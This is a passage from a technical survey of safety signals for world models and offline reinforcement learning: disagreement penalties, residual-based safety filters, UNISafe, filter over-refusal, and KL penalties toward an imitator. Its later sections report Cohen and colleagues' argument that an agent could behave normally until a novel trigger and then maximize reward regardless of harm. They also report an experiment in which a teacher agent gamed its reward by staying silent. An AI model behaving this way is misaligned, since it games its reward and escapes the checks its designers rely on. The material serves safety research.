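MOBILE did much worse on the hopper and the walker with a perfect model. The same would happen to any method that uses this training procedure and has a penalty that disappears when the model is perfect. A penalty on distance from the log would remain, since position 15 is still five positions from the nearest recorded one. It might limit the failure, but a penalty of fixed size could be too small to offset an estimate that keeps growing.

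Sims and colleagues conclude that disagreement penalties work on D4RL largely by accident. Model disagreement is higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Without a penalty, the value estimates exploded even though the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so inflated rewards can't have been the cause. If this is right, one penalty scoring higher than another on D4RL is weak evidence that it detects model errors better. Exploding value estimates don't affect planners that only add up the predicted rewards over a whole plan, because those planners don't use a value estimate.

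Longer rollouts make the final value estimate matter less. After H steps, its weight is γ^H. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tested this with NEUBAY, which stops a rollout when model disagreement exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to the highest disagreement found in the logged data, many rollouts lasted for hundreds of steps, and the average score on twelve D4RL datasets was 80.1. Lowering the threshold to the 99th percentile shortened the rollouts and cut the score to 45.1. At the 90th percentile, the score was 22.5 and the value estimates were far too high.

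NEUBAY predicts positions and speeds directly. In a Dreamer-style model, disagreement can stay low while a rollout drifts, so NEUBAY's stopping rule might let the rollout continue for hundreds of steps.

### Disagreement on Push-T

Khan and Šiljak used DINO-WM to test model disagreement on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher must push a T-shaped block into position. The model receives features from three camera frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action, so it must infer the block's position and motion from the images. A planner searches for actions whose predicted features match those of a goal image.

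They trained three predictors on different random samples of the recorded episodes. To measure errors in pixels, they also trained a probe, a small network that estimates the block's position from the features. The block is 120 pixels wide.

Disagreement can be measured in two ways. In open-loop mode, the models receive only the start of a run and then use their own predictions as input for up to 50 steps, as they do when a planner evaluates a plan. In monitoring mode, they predict one step ahead from the last three real frames.

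When the physics stayed the same, disagreement ranked physical errors fairly well one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. In open-loop mode, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 as disagreement became worse at identifying which rollouts had the largest errors. The drift that Berger and colleagues describe wasn't the cause, because disagreement kept rising over 50 steps.

Unusual actions caused a more serious problem for planning. By step 10, they had raised the physical error to 2.6 times its usual level (from 38 to 99 pixels), but had raised disagreement to only 1.2 times its usual level. By step 50, disagreement was lower for the unusual actions than for ordinary ones, so a disagreement penalty would favour the unusual plan at that length.

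Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics partway through a run. They used monitoring mode because the change doesn't reach the models in open-loop mode, so their predictions are exactly the same with or without it. They compared 200 pairs of runs that were identical until the change. The table shows how each quantity changed, with 1 meaning no change.

| Change | Error in block position | Observed residual | Disagreement |
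|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, where the block kept sliding after a push, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The figures for the shove are from the moment it happened, before it showed up in the models' inputs. Two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement had fallen to 0.74. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13, more than any physical change did.

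An alarm based on disagreement would therefore be less likely to go off on the slippery floor than when nothing had changed. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of unchanged runs, it went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

### Changed inputs and changed rules

The world can change in two ways after training. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(s,a), changes, and the robot meets unfamiliar states or actions. In concept shift, the rule p(s′ | s,a) changes, so a familiar action in a familiar state has a new result.

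Suppose the log holds 1,000 pushes with a force of 2 newtons, each of which moved the block about 4 centimetres. Someone then spills oil on the table, and the same push moves the block 9 centimetres. The log still contains the 1,000 similar pushes, so the density and the distance to the data are unchanged. The models all still predict about 4 centimetres, so their disagreement is also unchanged. But the prediction error has risen from almost zero to 5 centimetres. No penalty computed only from the log, the state and the action can detect this, because the oil hasn't changed any of them. The penalty can rise later if the oil makes the block slide into unfamiliar states.

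Khan and Šiljak argue that disagreement acts like an estimate of input density, which is why it rose when the lighting changed the images but not when the floor changed the rule. That fits their experiment, but disagreement does not always track density. For example, the straight lines fitted to two clusters agreed most closely in the gap between the clusters, where the data density was zero.

When the input includes several past frames, it can reveal a change in physics, because a sliding block moves differently from one that stops. The features did contain some of this information, since a classifier trained on examples from both floors scored the slippery one higher in about 77% of random pairs. But a density model trained only on the original floor would not have had the slippery-floor examples to learn from.

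The predictors made almost no use of the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed the motion from the history. On the slippery floor, where the block typically travelled 46 pixels over the three frames, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%, so the predictors did use the content of those frames.

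The predictors could fit the training data almost as well without learning about motion. All the data had the same friction, and the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Adding more varied models to the ensemble wouldn't help if none of them used the motion. Training on several levels of friction probably would help, but the next change might be in something else that had stayed constant in the data.

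The experiment covered only one task, in a deterministic simulator, with three predictors trained for about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model. Their errors on held-out data were more than twice the released model's. But the released model also ignored the block's motion, so light training doesn't explain that result. The probe was also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels compared with a typical prediction error of 7.9. But correcting for the probe's bias slightly increased the slippery floor's effect on physical error, from 2.79 times to 3.04.

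### Caution based on observed errors

The observed residual did rise on the slippery floor, because it compares the prediction with what happened. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) use it to decide how cautious a robot should be. Their safety filter lets the robot follow its usual policy until the risk seems too high, then switches to a safer one. A network estimates a safety value for each code, and a lower value means failure is harder to avoid.

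At each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted code and the code inferred from the new image. It uses recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction, then finds the lowest safety value within that radius. Suppose the predicted code has a safety value of 0.5, the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter takes over once the lowest value drops to 0.15. If the radius is 1, the lowest value is 0.3 and the robot carries on, but increasing the radius to 2 lowers it to 0.1 and the filter takes over.

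The radius adapts so that residuals exceed it about 20% of the time. The filter sets the radius so that a target share of past residuals lies outside it. In the simulated arm experiments, this target falls by 4 percentage points after a residual that exceeds the radius and rises by 1 after one that doesn't, so the changes balance when one residual in five exceeds it. The filter also caps the radius, using residuals from earlier runs, to avoid searching among physically meaningless codes.

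Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often residuals exceed the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the share of such steps is, with probability at least 95%, no more than

0.3 + 17/T

after T steps. This is 47% after 100 steps and about 32% after 1,000. The proof assumes that the new run is statistically like the earlier ones, which a sudden change in the physics can violate. It also doesn't guarantee safety, since a small residual can still matter if the robot is close to an obstacle.

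In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement was about the same inside and outside the zone, and a filter that relied on disagreement let the car crash. The residual rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

They also tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary model errors, their filter had the fewest failures. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its observations, the disagreement filter had fewer failures than theirs but often stalled the arm, and their filter completed the task most often. Disagreement can therefore be too high as well as too low. In this more complicated task, it was high so often that the robot could hardly get anything done.

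One experiment compared four filters over 480 replays of recorded movements on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the researchers jerked the tomato out of the pan, both the residual and disagreement filters prevented many failures. When they delayed the observations by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the residual filter. The delay test favours the residual filter, because comparing a prediction with an old image makes the residual larger even if the prediction is right. The replays also couldn't show whether a filter would stall the arm during normal operation.

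The residual is still available only after the robot has acted, so it can't help a car's planner anticipate the first patch of ice on a dry road. Once the car is on the ice, the filter can become more conservative, but this helps only if the next errors resemble the recent ones and there is still time to avoid a crash.

Detecting a change reliably can also take many steps. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) compared Dreamer's predictions of its code before and after it had seen each new image. Their detector raised an alarm when the gap exceeded a threshold computed from the model itself, with a false alarm rate of no more than 1%. On a simulated walking robot, it took an average of about 6 steps to detect higher friction and 17 to detect lower friction. On a standing humanoid, detecting lower friction took about 60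 steps. Changes to the damping in a four-legged robot took 90 to 113 steps to detect, and the detector's scores separated changed from unchanged conditions barely better than chance.

A large residual can also mean that the agent has reached an unfamiliar situation, even though the rules are the same. Zollicoffer and colleagues found this in a small grid world where the agent had always approached a door from the same side. When the agent saw the back of the door, the detector reported a change. In a test where the real change was that the goal had stopped working, training the agent from both sides of the door raised the detector's accuracy from 49% to 91%.

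## When prediction error and harm come apart

A signal that detected every model error could still miss harm, because a model can correctly predict a harmful outcome. Suppose there is a glass of water on the block-pushing table, and the log contains 300 pushes in which the block knocked a glass to the floor. Such pushes are common in the data, the world model predicts the next fall accurately, and all five models agree about it. If the reward depends only on how close the block gets to its target, neither a penalty for unfamiliar pushes nor a penalty for model disagreement discourages the robot from breaking the glass.

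An unfamiliar state can also be harmless. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, simulated a car that had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a square. Driving out of the square was safe, but the training data didn't cover the area outside, so the models disagreed about it. A rule against high disagreement would have penalized the car for getting away from the obstacle. Seo and colleagues therefore read the car's true position from the simulator and switched the rule off outside the square, which they could do only because they already knew that the area was safe.

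### What a trusted demonstrator adds

A behaviour prior can indicate harm if the data come from someone who avoids it. Suppose the robot can go round the glass or straight through it, and the log contains 500 visits to this spot. The table shows the behaviour penalty for each route (the negative natural log of its likelihood), calculated after adding one imaginary example of each route so that neither likelihood is zero.

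| Who collected the data | Went round | Went through | Penalty, round | Penalty, through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful person | 500 | 0 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| Half careful, half random | 375 | 125 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Random exploration | 250 | 250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If going through the glass earns 2 more in reward and the penalty has a weight of 1, the robot goes round only when its data come from the careful person. The penalties for the two routes differ by about 1.1 in the second log and not at all in the third, so the extra reward outweighs the difference in both.

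State density is the same in all three logs, since each has 500 visits to the spot. The models probably disagree less about the glass when the log has more collisions, because they learn what a collision looks like. So a disagreement penalty could discourage the robot least when the log contains the most broken glasses.

A prior learned from the careful person's data penalizes actions that the person avoided out of habit or for being slow, just as it penalizes dangerous ones. It also helps only with harms that the person cared about.

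Demonstrations can also help to define harm. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robot arms that handled groceries, and counted pressing too hard as a violation. With a limit of 50 newtons for every object, 45% of the robot's candidate actions were violations, but expert demonstrations also broke that limit in 92% of the runs with butter. Singh and colleagues then set a separate limit for each object, 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the experts' peak force and never below 50. The violation rate fell to 8.6%, although the robot's behaviour hadn't changed. The limit for butter became 260 newtons, which is sensible only if the experts were handling the butter acceptably.

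### Learning what failure looks like

Logged failures weaken a behaviour prior, but they help train a classifier to recognize failure. UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' method, combines such a classifier with ensemble disagreement. Like Cao and Bansal's method, it is a safety filter that overrides the robot's usual policy when an action looks too risky.

For each predicted code z, the classifier gives a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the code looks like a known failure. UNISafe also measures the disagreement u about the step that led to z, and treats the step as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. It combines the two as

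m = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. To look ahead, it computes a safety value with the rule

V(z) = min{ m, max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the code that follows action a. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or a step with high disagreement. This is essentially Kang and colleagues' update rule with the signs reversed, and with disagreement and known failures in place of low density. In practice, UNISafe adds a discount factor and trains a neural network to approximate V.

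Its measure of disagreement accounts for predicted noise. It is the entropy, or spread, of the models' pooled prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models predict slides of 3 and 5 centimetres, each give or take 0.5, their disagreement is about 0.68. If the margin is 3 centimetres instead, their disagreement is only about 0.05, because the predictions mostly overlap.

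### Setting the threshold

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, a way to choose a threshold from held-out examples with a guaranteed error rate. For a simulated block task, they held out 100 runs, found the 95th percentile of disagreement within each, and set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. For a new run from the same distribution, the chance is at least 95% that disagreement will be below ε on at least 95% of its steps.

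This procedure needs no examples of danger, so it limits only false alarms on familiar runs, not the number of dangerous steps that fall below the threshold. The threshold's exact value also matters. In a version of the car task where the data contained no failures, UNISafe recognized 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3.

### UNISafe's results

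In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 runs of the arm's usual policy, including failures. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the filter treats as unsafe | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
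| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar steps, after training only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and spread of average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

This is close to the fair comparison that Kang and colleagues' experiments lacked, because the density and disagreement filters both look ahead and use the same failure classifier. UNISafe's failure rate was four percentage points lower than the density filter's, a gap of about twice its standard error, counting only the randomness of the starting positions. Using the plain spread of the models' average predictions prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished. Taking noise into account, as UNISafe does, therefore mainly reduced needless caution.

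Training only on successes assumes, as learning from a trusted demonstrator does, that anything outside the good data is suspect. It worked about as well as the filter based only on labelled failures, but it had half as much training data, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

In another test, Seo and colleagues trained a policy offline and subtracted disagreement from its reward, as MOPO-style methods do. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe cut the failure rates to 26% and 36%, though 33% and 23% of runs then ended unfinished. Some of the improvement may come from UNISafe's failure classifier, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a moderate disagreement penalty for safety, since a large enough reward can outweigh it.

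UNISafe was also tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which had to remove a block without toppling the tower. It was trained on 720 runs, including 90 failures, then tested on replays of 50 runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with a filter based only on labelled failures. All the replays came from failed runs, so this result doesn't measure how often UNISafe would have interrupted a successful one.

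Disagreement made up for missing examples of failure, so it stopped helping once the log contained enough of them. On the car task, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 expert trips, which avoided danger, and added random trips, some of which hit the obstacle. With no random trips, the filter without disagreement separated safe states from unsafe ones no better than chance (50% balanced accuracy), while UNISafe, which uses disagreement, scored 84%. With 50 random trips, the filter without disagreement scored 84% and UNISafe scored 93%. With 500 or more, both scored 97%.

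UNISafe assumes that unfamiliar steps are unsafe, which can hinder a robot in complicated tasks. In Cao and Bansal's tests, the disagreement filter often stalled the simulated arm. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), uses out-of-distribution detection for almost the opposite purpose. Its method searches for the worst outcome that an action could plausibly have, such as an egg flipping over as it slides off a spatula. The detector excludes imagined outcomes that are unlike anything in the data, so that the robot doesn't reject an action because of an impossible disaster. On a real arm, the paper's filter cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

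### How many safe actions filters refuse

A filter's failure rate means little unless you also know how many safe actions it refuses, since refusing everything prevents every accident. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three filters on both measures. A planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's recorded position and speed. A filter checked each action and, if it refused the action, made the ball brake.

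All three filters used a classifier trained to recognize hazards, meaning actions that would lead to a collision. Mootz and colleagues used held-out hazards to set each filter's threshold so that it should accept at most 2% of hazards. Their guarantee therefore limits missed hazards, whereas UNISafe's limits false alarms. The filters differed in the code they gave the classifier. The first used the world model's ordinary code, the second used code from a world model that had also learned to predict hazards, and the third used code from a separate encoder trained only on hazard labels.

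| Filter | Safe actions refused | Pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 30% | 0% | 39% |
| World model that also predicts hazards | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 16% | 86% | 72% |

The two scenes in each pair differed only in where the block was, so the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The ordinary code was almost identical for both scenes in every pair because the encoder had discarded the block, even though it was in the images. The filter on this code met its target of accepting about 2% of hazards overall, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

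Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of all runs and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these figures were 6% and 1%. The other two filters had fewer wall collisions, largely because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

Mootz and colleagues also estimate over-refusal from a log. They group similar codes and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. Suppose three cells hold 40, 50 and 10 safe actions, along with 0, 1 and 20 hazards. The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe actions are in cells with hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard has to refuse all 60. In the maze, the overlap was at least 94% for the first two codes and about 45% for the separate encoder. The actual filters refused fewer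 safe actions because their classifiers could tell apart cases within a cell.

The experiment covered one simulated maze, and none of its filters used density or disagreement, but its main lesson applies to both signals. If two scenes have the same code, any density or disagreement computed from that code and a given action is the same for both, even if only one scene ends in a crash.

### Disagreement among sampled actions

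The robot arms in Singh and colleagues' experiments used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. To improve such a model's performance, engineers often generate several candidate actions and carry out the one a scoring program rates highest. BOKBO adds the option of doing nothing when even the best candidate seems unsafe. Singh and colleagues tested whether disagreement among the candidates could signal that the best one was unsafe.

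The rank correlation between disagreement and violations was −0.007, effectively zero. The program made all the candidates by adding random noise to one action. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the size of that noise, so it was measuring a setting the engineers had chosen.

This result isn't evidence against ensembles of world models, whose members can disagree because the data don't settle which of them is right. BOKBO's candidates came from one model with fixed parameters, so the distances between them didn't depend on what the model had failed to learn. When the candidates instead came from the model's own randomness, the correlation between disagreement and violations had a magnitude of about 0.20, which is weak but provides some information about safety.

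A small network trained directly on examples of violations did better, with a correlation of about 0.38 in magnitude. When BOKBO used this network to decide whether to act, the robot still acted 80% of the time, and the violation rate among the actions it carried out fell from 8.6% to 3.1%. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Staying close to an imitator

An agent usually can't consult its demonstrator about every action, so designers train an imitator on the demonstrator's behaviour and penalize the agent for departing from the imitator. Dreamer 4 and many language models use this kind of penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that it can fail even if the demonstrator is entirely trustworthy.

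The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions provide, on average, that they came from the agent and not the imitator. If the imitator gives an action a probability of p and the agent always takes it, the divergence is −ln p. For a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.9, however dangerous the action is. If the demonstrator would never take that action, the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, but the penalty is still about 6.9.

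A careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it can't rule them out in a new situation. Suppose one hypothesis is that the demonstrator always goes round the glass. Another is that the demonstrator goes round it until a red cup first appears on the table, then does whatever earns the most reward. If no red cup appears in the log, both hypotheses fit it equally well.

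Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter computer programs. A hypothesis whose program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight. If it takes 20 extra bits to describe an agent that waits for a red cup and then maximizes reward, that agent's total penalty is at most about 14, however long it then continues. Over a million actions, that averages at most about 0.000014 per action. Maximizing reward is simple to describe, which keeps the number of extra bits small.

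This would be harmless if the reward included everything that matters, but Cohen and colleagues assume that it doesn't. More training data barely helps, because their bound depends on the data only through how complicated the new event is, and they prove that simple events that have never happened run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

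### Silence in a language model

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when a second program rated the student's replies more positive. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 per conversation.

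The agent learned to say almost nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and the rating program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early in the conversation, because Mixtral assigns a higher probability to silence once a conversation has had some. With a budget of 20, the agent also learned to use single line breaks instead of double ones, which made room for more empty replies and therefore more reward.

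A budget of 10 lets the agent commit to behaviour that the imitator would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond this way to a student who says they didn't want to be a bother. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the trained agent's in 85% of pairs with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one.

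The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to switch an imitator into a simple, unwanted pattern. It doesn't test the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons other than earning the most reward, and Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Cohen and colleagues left out one of the four runs with the smaller budget because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

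### Objections to the argument

One objection is that human demonstrations should soon rule out the hypothesis that the demonstrator ruthlessly maximizes reward, because people make mistakes and pass up easy gains. Demonstrations can rule out a demonstrator who is always ruthless, but not one who becomes ruthless only after a new event, because until then that demonstrator would behave like an ordinary person.

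Another objection is that if an agent can extrapolate reward to a new situation, an imitator should also be able to extrapolate normal behaviour. This is partly right, since nothing in principle makes behaviour harder to predict than reward. But people often approve of results they would never have reached that way, such as a chess win through moves they wouldn't have considered. The agent can then expect reward for actions outside the record of what people did, which gives it a reason to go where the imitator is least certain.

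Some people would rather fix the reward. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* calls staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" than working out what you care about and optimizing that. But Cohen and colleagues' argument is about cases where the designers have tried to do this and missed something.

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, another commenter suggests applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the agent's behaviour would have to look normal too. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in a summary, even if each further moment of silence is unsurprising. The commenter notes that someone would have to test whether unusual summaries get low probabilities.

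Designers also differ in how they use the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes it as a standard part of training language models on human preferences, but notes that best practices differ when a program can check the answers. The argument matters more for systems that rely more on the penalty for safety.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

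Suppose two hypotheses remain. In a familiar situation, one assigns probability 0.9 to going round the glass and 0.1 to going through it, while the other assigns 1 and 0. The imitator goes round with probability 0.9, never goes through, and asks for help with probability 0.1. When the red cup appears, one hypothesis might assign probability 1 to the demonstrator going round, and the other might assign probability 1 to the demonstrator going through. The imitator then gives both actions probability 0, so it always asks for help.

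If the set contains the true description of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so the agent can't take that action under any finite limit.

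This method combines ideas from both sides of the dispute. It keeps the agent close to trusted behaviour, but uses disagreement to decide where the record of that behaviour is a reliable guide. The disagreement is about what the demonstrator would do, so it doesn't go away when a world model predicts the broken glass perfectly.

The main difficulty is building a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the true one, because a larger set leads to more requests for help. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million, keeping it in the set with 99% probability requires a cutoff below one in a hundred million. The theory guarantees that the chance of asking for help shrinks towards zero over time, but a person has to be available until then. The exact method is also impossible to compute.

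An ensemble of imitators could approximate the set. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a mistake could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. If every imitator in the ensemble wrongly predicts that the demonstrator would go through the glass, the agent is allowed to break it.
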